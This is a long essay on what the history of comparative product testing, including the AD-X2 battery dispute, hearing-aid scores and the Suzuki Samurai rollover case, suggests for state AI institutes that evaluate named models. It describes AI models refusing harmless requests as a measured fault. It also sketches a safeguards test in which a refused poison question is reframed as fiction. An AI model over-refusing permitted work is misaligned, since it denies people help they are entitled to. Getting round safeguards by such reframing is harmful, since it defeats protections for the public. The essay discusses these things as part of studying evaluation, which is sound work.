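# What public consumer-testing institutions suggest about state evaluation of AI behaviour

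## Comparative product testing and state AI institutes

Comparative product testing means putting competing products through the same test and publishing the results, so that buyers can see how one washing machine, child seat or car compares with another. Governments, foundations and consumer associations have done it for about a century. They name the products and the makers, which makes the results useful to buyers and painful to companies. Manufacturers have responded by improving their products, going to court, lobbying, and sometimes tuning a product to the test.

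Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test artificial intelligence. Some now publish findings about particular commercial models, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of those findings concern behaviour, including what a model refuses to do, what it will help with and whether it misleads. Product testers have long published official or semi-official verdicts on named companies' goods, and have sometimes got them wrong. It is unclear how much of their experience applies to language models, which are stranger things to test than household appliances.

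In the strict sense, a *comparative test* uses one method to test several competing products and presents the results so that readers can compare them. *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017), the international guide from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations, distinguishes comparative testing from market surveillance and quality control. Market surveillance checks whether a product meets a standard or a law, and the product either passes or fails. Quality control takes many samples of one model to see how consistent production is. A comparative test grades products, often from best to worst, so a product can meet every legal requirement and still come last. The guide counts crash-test programmes for new cars and restaurant guides with stars as comparative tests.

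### The steps of a test

Testing is expensive, so a tester first has to decide which products to test. The British consumer association Which? reviews its list regularly, according to its *Why we test what we test*, and in 2025 it stopped testing several smaller categories, including cot mattresses, wine coolers and smart plugs. The tester then has to choose models within each product group. The German motoring club ADAC begins every test by studying the market and chooses models that are comparable and relevant to consumers. For goods, it also considers price, market importance and novelty. Under the ISO/IEC guide, a tester that covers only part of the market should explain the limits.

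A manufacturer that supplies its own samples can pick out a good one or build one specially, so the ISO/IEC guide calls for random selection from the same goods that consumers get. *Research & Testing*, from the American organisation Consumer Reports, sets out a stricter rule. The organisation accepts no free samples, and its shoppers, some of them anonymous, pay the full retail price. It buys house paint and food in different parts of the country because these can vary with climate or region. A comparative test often rests on a single sample of each product. The guide's justification is that any item on the shelf falls within quality limits that the manufacturer itself set, though it recommends that a tester with substantial doubts buy another.

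The *test protocol* is the written set of rules for what to sample, under what conditions to test it, what to measure and how to score the results. Testers usually start from published standards, but these often set only minimum requirements and cover little about convenience or performance above the minimum, so testers add their own methods. *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known testing organisation, gives an example. To test a beard trimmer's durability, the testers mount it on a rig where it cuts horsehair for a simulated seven years. Experts then compare its cutting, noise and heat with its condition when new. Someone had to decide that horsehair was close enough to a beard and that seven years was a fair lifetime, and protocols contain many such decisions.

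The tester generally uses one laboratory, chosen by tender, to take the measurements. Another laboratory might not reproduce the exact figures, but the ISO/IEC guide allows this as long as the method is repeatable enough to give a consistent ranking. Short laboratory tests cannot measure some qualities, such as reliability. Consumer Reports predicts reliability from surveys, inviting roughly 3 million members in a typical year to answer questions about products they own.

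The tester must then combine the measurements into a verdict by giving each one a numerical weight that sets how much it counts in the total. Consumer Reports bases a car's overall score on road tests, reliability, owner satisfaction and safety, and updates the score when new data arrive.

Before publishing, many testers give manufacturers *prior notice* by showing them the method or findings for comment. Stiftung Warentest sends manufacturers the test programme before laboratory work begins and the measured data afterwards, before it has rated or weighted them. Under the ISO/IEC guide, a manufacturer that disputes a result should promptly supply data to show that the result is wrong or exceptional, or that the method did not suit the product, so a general complaint is not enough. If a result looks exceptional, the tester takes further samples.

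The last step is publication. A *named result* identifies the product and its maker. According to the guide, published results should state facts in terms a consumer can follow and give the dates of purchase and testing, and major errors should be corrected quickly. The dates deserve more attention than they usually get, because manufacturers change products, sometimes without changing the name.

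### Who does the testing

Four kinds of body do this work. They differ in whom they answer to and in what they can do about a bad result.

A *regulator* has legal authority. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, traces back to a 1966 act of Congress. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the agency enforces government standards and regularly measures features such as handling and braking. They also report that this work had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

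A *state laboratory* takes measurements and develops methods but cannot order a product off the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is an example. NIST also works on AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a new programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

A *state-founded foundation* is set up by a government but works at some distance from it. The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964. The foundation buys products anonymously, commissions outside laboratories to test them and carries no advertisements.

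An *independent consumer body* has no public power. Consumer Reports, founded in 1936, gets most of its money from members and donors and takes no advertising. It expects to spend more than $30 million in a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services. It can act against a bad product only by telling people about it, but this can have considerable influence. Some companies run its tests in their own quality departments, and some of its methods have become part of industry standards.

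Real bodies mix these types. The US road safety agency, for one, publishes graded crash ratings alongside its pass-or-fail rules.

### State AI institutes and what they test

A state AI institute is a government-backed technical body that tests AI models, researches how to test them, and shares what it learns with other governments, companies and academics. Most have no power to approve or ban a model. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that they lack direct regulatory power, and Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* reports that they have very little regulatory authority. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it has regulatory powers.

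The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both published findings on named commercial models, including several CAISI reports on Chinese models. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", which has caused some confusion, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its earlier reports carry the old name.

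The US AI testing agency most resembles a state laboratory, but it is close to the government of the day and may be getting closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an account of staff reporting informally to a White House office. The US framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August without releasing it, and it was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

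In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute says the science is too young for an evaluation to work as a "certification" that a system is safe. Its procedure resembles a product tester's. It documents, reviews and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts testing the model. It differs from Stiftung Warentest on prior notice, because it wants to share enough with developers for them to trust the results without showing them the full method.

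Such institutes measure three kinds of things. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For example, AI Security Institute staff hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether a model equipped with software tools can find it. Testers give the model better instructions and extra tools, because a failure might only mean that they had not helped it enough.

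A *behavioural finding* is a result about what a model tends to do, such as refuse, comply, mislead or favour a political view. One example is the share of a thousand harmless questions about medicines that a chatbot declines to answer.

*Safeguards* are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A *safeguards test* measures how well they hold up against someone trying to get round them. A tester might ask how to make a poison, get a refusal, and then ask again with the question presented as a scene from a novel.

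A car can be tested in the same three ways: for its top speed on a track, the fuel it burns on an ordinary commute, and how long its locks hold up a thief. The three tests are easier to confuse with models, because all of them can consist of typing in questions and reading the answers. The same refusal counts differently in each. It is a success in a safeguards test and a fault on the medicine questions. In a capability evaluation it gets in the way of measuring what the model can do, so AI Security Institute testers ask developers for a "Helpful Only" version of the model, one without the usual training to be harmless.

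Behaviour is probably the hardest of the three to establish. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour is difficult to trace to its design, because developers build generative AI for open-ended use and the same input can produce different outputs. They argue for observing how systems perform in different real-world settings, treating them as black boxes if necessary.

### How weights decide a ranking

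Suppose a tester finds that model A helps with 4% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while model B helps with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones (the numbers are invented). To rank the models, the tester needs a single number for each, such as a weighted sum of the two percentages, where lower is better.

| Weight on helping with harm | Weight on refusing harmless requests | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Winner |
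|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 + 4.0 = 7.2 | 8.0 + 1.0 = 9.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 + 10.0 = 12.0 | 5.0 + 2.5 = 7.5 | B |

Both rows use the same measurements with different weights. A ranks first when the weight on helping with harm is above 5/7, or about 0.71, and B ranks first below that. If one model had been better on both measures, it would have ranked first under any weights. The weights therefore decide the order only when each product is better on a different measure, which is usually the case.

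More careful measurement will not determine how much weight to give harmful answers relative to needless refusals. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Model A would answer 4 of the harmful requests and refuse 1,980 of the harmless ones, while model B would answer 10 and refuse 495. Choosing A prevents six harmful answers but causes 1,485 more needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends a great deal on whether the harmful answers are offensive poems or instructions for making a nerve agent.

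A tester can reduce this difficulty. The ISO/IEC guide allows testers to produce different rankings for different types of user from the same tests, and a tester that publishes the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights. Most readers will look at the ranking anyway, and manufacturers know it. Industry experts sit on the committees that advise Stiftung Warentest, and the Federation of German Industries' handbook for them, BDI (2009), lists weighting among the subjects on which they should advise. In a tip sheet, BDI tells them to ensure that the test criteria and their weights fit practice and experience in the market.

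A protocol involves many choices besides weights, and three questions help in comparing testing bodies' records. The first is who chose the protocol, which may have been the tester alone, a committee that included manufacturers, or a government with a stake in the answer. The second is how the tester published the results: whether it included names, whether it gave a grade or separate figures, and whether it described enough of the method for an outsider to check. The third is how the manufacturers responded. Some will fix the fault, some will sue or lobby, and others will *design for the test*, changing a product so that it scores better without a matching improvement in use.

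## The battery additive AD-X2 and US rules on naming brands

The US National Bureau of Standards, the state laboratory that later became NIST, tried to avoid trouble with manufacturers by rarely naming their products. It tested goods mostly for other federal agencies that wanted to buy them or check a seller's claims. According to NIST's own history, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, such tests took about 1% of the budget in 1952, and those for the two agencies that pursued dishonest sellers, the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, cost only $25,000. Even so, the bureau's director lost his job in a dispute over one of those sellers, though he got it back.

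The agency that asked for a test owned the report and decided who saw it. When the bureau learned something useful about a whole class of goods, it published a cheap pamphlet for the public and left the brands out. It sometimes printed brand names, for example in data on how well building materials absorb sound, but only if the makers agreed. It did not let companies use its name in advertising.

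According to the bureau's historian, every alternative caused trouble. If the bureau named a product that fell short, the maker could call this unfair and dispute the results. If it approved a product, competitors could complain of unfair treatment. Even the seemingly safer course of condemning a whole class without naming anyone let a maker reply that his own product was different, and some did.

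### Aquella and the missing second report

In 1942 Leandro Tomarkin, a Swiss scientist living in New York, asked the bureau to test a waterproofing paint called Aquella. The bureau did not normally test for private individuals, but the director agreed because wartime builders needed cheap waterproofing. Staff painted four masonry walls and in December rated two of them excellent and two good. Such tests usually ran for several years, but this one had run for a summer, and nobody marked the report as preliminary. By June 1943 the bureau had lowered its ratings to three good and one poor. It wrote a second report for the Federal Trade Commission, which had asked for later results. Tomarkin had a copy of the first report and probably never received the second.

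The first report carried a notice forbidding publication. In 1944 a New York City board printed it in full anyway and approved the paint. Two admiring magazine articles followed, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the bureau asking about Aquella. Edward Condon, by then the director, sent them a letter saying that Aquella worked no better than other coatings. The governor of Georgia took up the case of people who hoped to sell the paint, and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the bureau, withdrew the letter.

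Nobody disputed the measurements, but the bureau had failed to get the second report to the people using the first. Confidentiality made this worse because the bureau could not easily publicly correct a result it had never meant to publish.

### A general circular and one man's powder

The next dispute concerned car batteries. As a lead-acid battery discharges, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging turns them back into active material. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow into a hard mass that makes it difficult to charge. Mechanics call such a battery "sulfated", and slow, repeated charging will often revive it. From about 1915, sellers also offered powders and liquids that were supposed to revive sulfated batteries. Sceptics called these products "battery dopes".

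The bureau began testing these additives in 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued Letter Circular 302, which dismissed them as a class and named no brand.

Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. His consultant was Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist and co-author of a standard textbook. In April 1948 Randall wrote to the bureau that the powder, a mixture of sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, behaved differently from the ordinary salts. George Vinal, who ran the bureau's battery work, answered that there could be no difference once the salts had dissolved. He also declined to test the product, since the bureau tested commercial goods only when a government agency asked. Ritchie could therefore tell customers that the circular did not apply to AD-X2, because the bureau had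 never tested it.

Vinal tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949. The result was negative, but policy kept him from telling anyone, and in June he was still writing letters that implied he had not tested it. The National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded body that campaigned against misleading advertising, pressed for permission to name the product. Condon gave permission in July 1950, against the policy of the National Bureau of Standards, and the business group sent out 50,000 copies of a bulletin. Several magazines took Ritchie's side, and his sales rose.

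Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last, after the bureau published Circular 504 that January. The circular reported laboratory work and an Army field test on 200 batteries, and identified the additives only by code. At Ritchie's urging, distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the bureau between July and December. The bureau's staff noticed that the distributors' complaint kept changing. They first complained that the bureau had refused to test the product, then that it had not tested it in the field, and finally that laboratory tests were worth something but the bureau's were not.

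### The June 1952 test

Allen Astin, a physicist who had succeeded Condon, tried to end the argument with a test procedure that Ritchie supplied. He wrote to Ritchie beforehand that if the test did not show that the product was useful, he would expect Ritchie to admit it.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the design of the test. The bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries of a type common in buses, which had been in storage for about four years. Nine were rejected after inspection because they had raised terminals or damaged plates. A battery shop rewired the other 16 to make 32 six-volt batteries, and Ritchie approved all of them.

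The test used 32 batteries in 16 pairs, and half of the batteries received the powder. In ten pairs, both batteries had the same treatment. In the other six, only one got the powder. Astin chose the batteries with a table of random numbers, treated them with one helper from outside the battery laboratory, and told no one else which ones had been treated. Staff took no readings before charging began, because a change in the readings might have revealed which batteries held the powder.

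Charging took about four days. The staff then discharged 22 of the batteries at up to 300 amperes, roughly what it takes to start an engine. They removed the plates from the other ten, and nine judges, including Ritchie, compared them without knowing which batteries had been treated.

The 11 treated batteries gave 208.32 watt-hours on average and the 11 untreated ones 205.93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judges could not tell the treated plates from the untreated ones. At 300 amperes the untreated batteries did slightly better, by a statistically significant six or seven watt-hours each.

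The bureau's statisticians also looked at the specific gravity of the acid, its density relative to water, which rises as a battery charges. They took the ten pairs in which both batteries had the same treatment. The rises added up to 1.071 for the five untreated pairs and 0.992 for the five treated ones, so if the powder did anything, it slowed charging. If the powder had no effect, each pair would have shown the same rise whether or not Astin had treated it, and his random draw was one of 252 equally likely ways to split ten pairs into two groups of five. The group labelled untreated totals 1.071 or more in 7 of those splits, so the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.028, or 0.056 if an equally large gap in the other direction would also have counted. This reasoning does not require the batteries to be alike, which was useful because they were old and nobody knew their histories.

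Leaving half the batteries untreated was the most important part of the design. Those batteries recovered too, because slow charging alone revives many sulfated batteries. Astin later told a Senate committee that if he had put the powder in all of them, he would have had the same experience as Ritchie's satisfied customers.

Ritchie rejected the result. His procedure had called for removing some acid and adding water whenever the specific gravity rose above 1.280. The bureau objected that the powder makes the acid denser, so staff might dilute only the treated batteries. Astin thought they had agreed on a limit of 1.325, with any dilution applied to every cell on the same charging line, but nobody had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and listed nine others.

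He had a slightly stronger case than it might seem. Judging by the bureau's own table, the acid in those ten pairs finished at about 1.31 on average, with or without the powder, so his limit would have applied, while the bureau's never did. It is hard to believe that his limit would have rescued a failing product, though. The bureau later found a slight benefit only when the battery discharged slowly and the acid was below 1.100, which is far weaker than any acid his rule would have produced. But because the amendment was unwritten, he could dispute a test he had helped to design, and a signed page would have made that much harder.

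### The MIT results and the firing of Astin

Ritchie's allies on the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. Harold Weber, a chemical engineer there, reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells. In December 1952 the committee issued a press release with a commentary by the chemist Keith Laidler, who wrote that the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. Laidler was working for Ritchie, but the release presented him as a consultant to the committee.

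The MIT team did not judge AD-X2's commercial value in its report, and the press release left out team member James Beattie's comment that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. The team had used very dilute acid. *The Astin Case*, published in Physics Today in May 1953, reported that it had tested mostly at discharge rates of 5 to 10 amperes, whereas starting a car takes 200 to 300. The bureau tried to reproduce MIT's eight findings and could confirm one, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles. Plain sodium and magnesium sulfates had the same effect. By then newspapers had reported that two eminent laboratories disagreed, though the laboratories had mostly measured different things.

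In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, issued a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's mail. Three days later the new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, persuaded the Postmaster General to suspend it. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, according to the historian Martin (2025). On March 24 one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough, because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place".

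That remark made Weeks notorious among scientists, but some of his complaints were reasonable. Although the bureau did not claim to approve or condemn products, Weeks said that the Post Office treated it as a "Supreme Court" in fraud cases, and the Federal Trade Commission relied on it in much the same way. A small firm could lose its mail and its advertising because of a laboratory that had no formal power over it. Weeks also objected that the bureau had discussed its forthcoming publications with people who might want the additive off the market. Vinal had asked the National Better Business Bureau for its opinion on revising the 1931 circular, while Ritchie got no prior notice of a circular that damaged his business.

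Weeks also withdrew Circular 504 and the bureau's other publications on additives. An official in his department had already told the bureau to burn every copy of the circular, and the two sides settled for locking them away. As far as the bureau's historian could find out, nobody ever lifted the ban. (CAISI, the AI testing centre in the same agency, had its own changes of leadership and halt in publication in 2026.)

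Scientists protested at once. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, including people working on guided missiles, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences refused to have the Academy review the battery work unless Astin stayed on temporarily. Weeks agreed on April 17, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, and in August he reinstated Astin permanently. The Academy's committee reported in October. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quoted its findings that the bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the additive was "without merit".

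### What the bureau lost

Astin's supporters won the fight over his job, but he never persuaded the politicians about the battery powder. At the Senate hearings in June 1953, the chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking why experienced fleet managers would keep buying something useless. They "can't be all fools", he told Astin. Astin replied that a manager would learn something by treating half the fleet's batteries and checking both halves every month, which none of Ritchie's witnesses seems to have done. Martin points out that each refinement that made the tests more convincing to scientists gave sceptical senators another reason to doubt them. The tests were done in a laboratory rather than a garage, were shorter than a battery's life, and used unfamiliar statistics. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory.

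The bureau's findings fared worse in the legal proceedings. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, citing substantial disagreement about the product and too little proof that Ritchie meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case in 1954 that ran to 103 sessions. Its examiner decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the full commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as approved by the government, and the commission ordered him to stop in 1960.

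A second committee, set up to review the bureau's work as a whole, recommended that the Secretary of Commerce share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the bureau could keep to science. The bureau eventually gave up most such testing, though it continued to measure hearing aids for another agency. It also transferred its weapons work, with about 2,000 staff, to the armed forces on the same committee's advice. NIST's historian considers the AD-X2 affair only part of the cause of that transfer, and thinks the bureau may have come out of the episode stronger. That seems right about its standing with scientists, but it was weaker as a source of public information about products.

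The historian also suggests that customers were happy with the powder because each packet came with good instructions, which were to clean the terminals, top up the fluid and charge slowly. Someone who had paid for the powder was likely to follow them. Ritchie had always demanded field evidence, and a long-term test in ordinary service eventually provided some. In July 1953 the Academy's committee had the bureau treat three of six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones, though six cells is a very small sample.

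### The hearing-aid scores

By the late 1960s the argument had moved from whether the government should name products to whether it could refuse to name them when asked. The Veterans Administration bought hearing aids for former soldiers and had tested models since 1955 to choose among them. The National Bureau of Standards took the measurements, and the Veterans Administration used a formula to turn each model's raw scores into a single "quality point score", which it weighed against price. It gave each manufacturer the raw scores for its own models but did not disclose the final scores to anyone.

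The public got much vaguer information. The National Bureau of Standards (1970) published a 55-cent guide with general information on hearing and hearing aids. In a later consumer series, the Bureau told readers that manufacturers and sellers would still be their main source of product information.

Consumers Union, now called Consumer Reports, asked for the hearing-aid scores in 1967, soon after the Freedom of Information Act gave everyone a right to government records, with some exceptions. The Veterans Administration refused, and Consumers Union sued. The government relied partly on the exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Judge Croake (1969), in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, rejected this argument because the information had not come from the manufacturers. They had supplied the hearing aids, but government staff had produced the data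 at public expense. The scoring formula was not protected as internal advice either, because it was mathematics rather than a recommendation.

On that reasoning, Consumers Union should have received everything. But Croake held that a court could withhold records if the agency proved that releasing them would do significantly more harm than good, so he ordered the agency to release only the raw scores for 1968. Consumers Union appealed to get the comparative scores and the formula, as Circuit Judge Anderson recorded.

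The formula's weights were a matter of judgement. In one later year, when the programme covered 123 models, the National Bureau of Standards explained that an advisory group of hearing specialists and physicists had approved the weights. Readers could not dispute those experts' choices while the formula was secret.

### Section 6(b) and the right to be warned

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 to protect people from dangerous household goods. Section 6(b) of its founding act restricts what the commission may publish about an identifiable company. It legally requires the commission to notify the company before publishing, which Stiftung Warentest does as a matter of practice. Germany and other countries have their own laws on official product information.

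The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*. If the public could readily work out who made a product, the commission must normally send the maker a summary of the information at least 15 days before publishing it and allow the maker to comment. Until 2008 the period was 30 days. The commission must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the act. If the maker asks, the commission must publish the maker's comments too, so far as the law permits.

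A maker that still considers the information inaccurate gets at least five more days' notice and can ask a federal court to block publication. The court can do so if the commission has not taken those reasonable steps. Congress added this right to sue in 1981. If the commission publishes a false or misleading statement that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish an equally prominent retraction.

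The commission can shorten the waiting period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require less notice. The notice rules do not apply when the commission has gone to court over an imminent hazard, or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule. Stricter rules protect hazard reports that companies submit themselves. According to a CPSC fact sheet, the commission generally cannot disclose those reports unless it has sued the company, accepted a plan to correct the problem, obtained the company's permission or found that public safety requires disclosure.

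Defenders of section 6(b) point out that investigators' suspicions are often wrong. The law firm Mintz (2020) argues that many investigations find no hazard, and that a warning about a sound product ruins reputations without making anyone safer. It adds that companies would tell the commission less if they expected to read what they said in the press. *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* (Gentine, 2019) defended the rules after the commission had accidentally disclosed sensitive information. Ritchie would have welcomed such a law, because it would have given him a summary of the 1950 bulletin and a chance to reply before 50,000 copies went out, though the business group did print a short statement from him.

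Critics of section 6(b) argue that people can get hurt while the commission and the company correspond. In *Delay and Secrecy*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Gregg calls the process laborious and time-consuming. The main example is a warning about infant sleepers. According to Public Citizen, the commission knew that Fisher-Price's sleepers had been linked to numerous deaths, but it issued a general warning that named no product, probably because of section 6(b). The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023) argued that the section should be repealed because it keeps the commission from informing the public about hazards, which is an important part of its job. The federation was responding to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), a proposal to revise the commission's disclosure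 rules.

Under the section, the commission decides whether to name a product and only a court can stop it, as Mintz points out. Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* is therefore legally wrong to describe the section as giving companies "an effective veto", but the description is closer to the truth in practice. A company with good lawyers can make naming its product slow and expensive, and an agency with many hazards to deal with may settle for a general warning.

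The National Bureau of Standards discovered with its 1931 circular that readers of a general warning cannot tell whether it covers the product they own, and that any maker can say it means somebody else's. Buyers of a battery powder that did nothing lost a few dollars, but a parent who reads a general warning about infant sleepers may go on using the one the commission had in mind. Fifteen days' notice seems reasonable for the sake of accuracy when the product is merely disappointing. When children are dying, the commission already has the power to shorten the wait, and the sleeper case suggests that it has been too reluctant to do so.

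## Consumers Union and the Suzuki Samurai

Section 6(b) applies only to a federal agency. A private tester can name a product without warning the maker, but the maker can then sue. By 2003, Consumers Union, which published Consumer Reports and later took the magazine's name, had faced about a dozen lawsuits important enough to appear in published law reports. One of them, over the Suzuki Samurai, depended on whether the testers had changed their test to make the vehicle tip over.

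### Money from readers

Consumers Union has relied on its readers since 1936. It accepts no advertising or free samples, so manufacturers cannot punish a bad review by withdrawing them. A spokesman told Claims Journal (2007) that it was testing over 3,100 products a year. It now tests, rates or reviews more than 10,000 products and services.

A tester funded by its readers still needs their attention, and alarming findings attract it. Suzuki's lawyers stressed this incentive. Around the time of the Samurai test, Consumers Union spent about $30 million on a new headquarters and went heavily into debt, and it later used the Samurai in its fundraising. Consumers Union replied that announcing the result at a press conference had reduced sales of the magazine.

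### The Samurai on the track

Suzuki introduced the Samurai, a small, light sport-utility vehicle, to the United States in 1985 and had sold about 150,000 by 1988. News stories had already described it as unstable, and in February 1988 the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate. Consumers Union's testers also had their own reason to worry before they began, because an employee had rolled the organization's Samurai onto its side at 15 mph on a snowy gravel road while breaking it in.

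*Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the test in detail. Since 1973 Consumers Union had driven cars through a course of traffic cones that simulated a sudden swerve round a child and back into lane. The driver began to turn 60 feet before the obstacle and had to be back in lane within 60 feet after it.

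On 20 April 1988 two professional drivers took the Samurai through this course 37 times without trouble. One rated it above the other three vehicles, a Jeep Cherokee, a Jeep Wrangler and an Isuzu Trooper II. A former employee said that Irwin Landau, the magazine's editorial director, then told staff, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the technical director, tried the course, although he was not a test driver. On his tenth run, at 45 mph, he swung too wide and had to steer back sharply, and two wheels rose about a foot off the ground.

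Robert Knoll, the head of car testing, redesigned the course to reproduce Pittle's mistake. Drivers now began to turn 50 feet before the obstacle, which stood three feet further to the left. The Samurai had outriggers, side wheels that keep a vehicle from rolling over completely.

| Date | Course | Driver | Result for the Samurai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Standard | Sheehan | 16 runs, no tip-up |
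| 20 April | Standard | Small | 21 runs, no tip-up |
| 20 April | Standard | Pittle | Tipped up on run 10 |
| 26 April | Modified | Wood | Tipped up on run 15 |
| 26 April | Modified | Small | Tipped up on run 2 |
| 12 May | Modified | Small | Tipped up on run 5 |
| 12 May | Modified | Wood | Tipped up on run 2 |

The May runs used a newer Samurai with softer suspension. Neither the Jeeps nor the Isuzu tipped up on the modified course, though they began knocking over cones at about 40 mph. In June Consumers Union announced that it would rate the Samurai "Not Acceptable", and in its July article it called the vehicle unfit for its intended use.

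Suzuki later charged that Consumers Union had rigged the test. It pointed to Landau's remark, to the testers' cheers on the videotape and to the new course, which Consumers Union introduced only after the Samurai had passed the old one. The trial judge in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California) listed ten such points. According to one, Landau drafted the article before all the other vehicles had finished the modified course, and praised a vehicle that had not yet finished it. That looks worse than the cheering, because he was writing up the comparison before the tests were complete.

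Consumers Union's best defence was its article, which described the clean runs, Pittle's steering error and the new position of the cones. A careful reader could see that the testers had made the course harder after the Samurai passed. Pittle was less careful at the press conference, where he called the modified course "benign", which he later conceded was not accurate.

In September 1988 NHTSA refused to open an investigation. It found the test results "cause for some concern" but said that the procedure depended on the driver and that a driver could probably make any light utility vehicle roll over that way. It also found the Samurai's crash record similar to that of other such vehicles and much better than the Ford Bronco II's. Consumers Union answered that the Samurai had rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents in 1986, more than double the average for sport-utility vehicles.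 It thought NHTSA had counted only fatal rollovers, of which there were 6 for every 100,000 Samurais on the road and 19 for every 100,000 Bronco IIs. Both sets of figures could be right, because a vehicle that rolls over readily when it crashes may still have few fatal rollovers if it rolls at low speed or its owners drive less.

### Changing a protocol after seeing results

A tester who can keep changing a course until a disliked vehicle fails can probably make most vehicles look bad, but one who can never change it will miss hazards that the old course was not built to find. Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge who sided with Consumers Union, gave the example of a clothes dryer that is said to catch fire. If ordinary loads come out unharmed, a sensible tester tries more flammable fabrics that people have begun to use. Kozinski thought a test, new or old, should reflect conditions that consumers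 might occasionally face. The old course had also not been much of a rollover test. None of the 500 vehicles tested earlier had rolled over, so the Samurai's clean runs might have meant that it was stable, or only that the course was too gentle.

This is a good argument for building a new course, but it does not make the comparison fair. Knoll had copied the path on which the Samurai tipped. When NHTSA reviewed the manoeuvre years later, it noted that a course tuned to one vehicle may not be the worst case for another. A Jeep might have tipped on some path that nobody tried, and the testers could have found out only by searching for its weak point as hard as they had searched for the Samurai's.

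The Trooper's four upright runs are weak evidence that it was more stable than the Samurai. If we count each driver's runs up to his first tip-up, the Samurai tipped up 4 times in 24 runs on the modified course, or one run in six. A vehicle with the same risk would stay upright through four runs with probability (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, though this calculation is rough because no two runs were identical. Later tests provide better evidence. Consumers Union kept testing sport-utility vehicles, and by 1996 only one other, that year's Isuzu Trooper, had tipped up.

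It seems reasonable to change a protocol after seeing results if the new version tests a situation users may really face, and if the tester reports how the products did under the old one. The runs that prompted the change should count only as a reason to investigate further. Before any vehicle drives the new course, the testers should write down the speeds, the number of runs and what counts as a failure, and then put every vehicle through the full protocol. Consumers Union did well on disclosure but poorly on equal treatment. The AI Security Institute approves experiments before it tests a model, which would at least make a late change easy to spot.

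Later events partly supported both sides. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to develop a rollover test in which vehicles are driven, as Consumers Union had urged. NHTSA considered the Consumers Union manoeuvre but chose simpler ones, with one or two steering movements instead of four. By 2004 it was using robotic controllers to reduce the driver's influence.

### What the courts protected

Consumers Union had already won an important case over a much smaller matter. In May 1970 its magazine reported that instruments heard through a new Bose loudspeaker system "tended to wander about the room", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* records. Bose asked for a retraction, did not get one, and sued. The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and he did not believe the reviewer's testimony that "about the room"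 had meant along the wall. The judge awarded Bose some $211,000, including interest, according to the lawyer Goodale.

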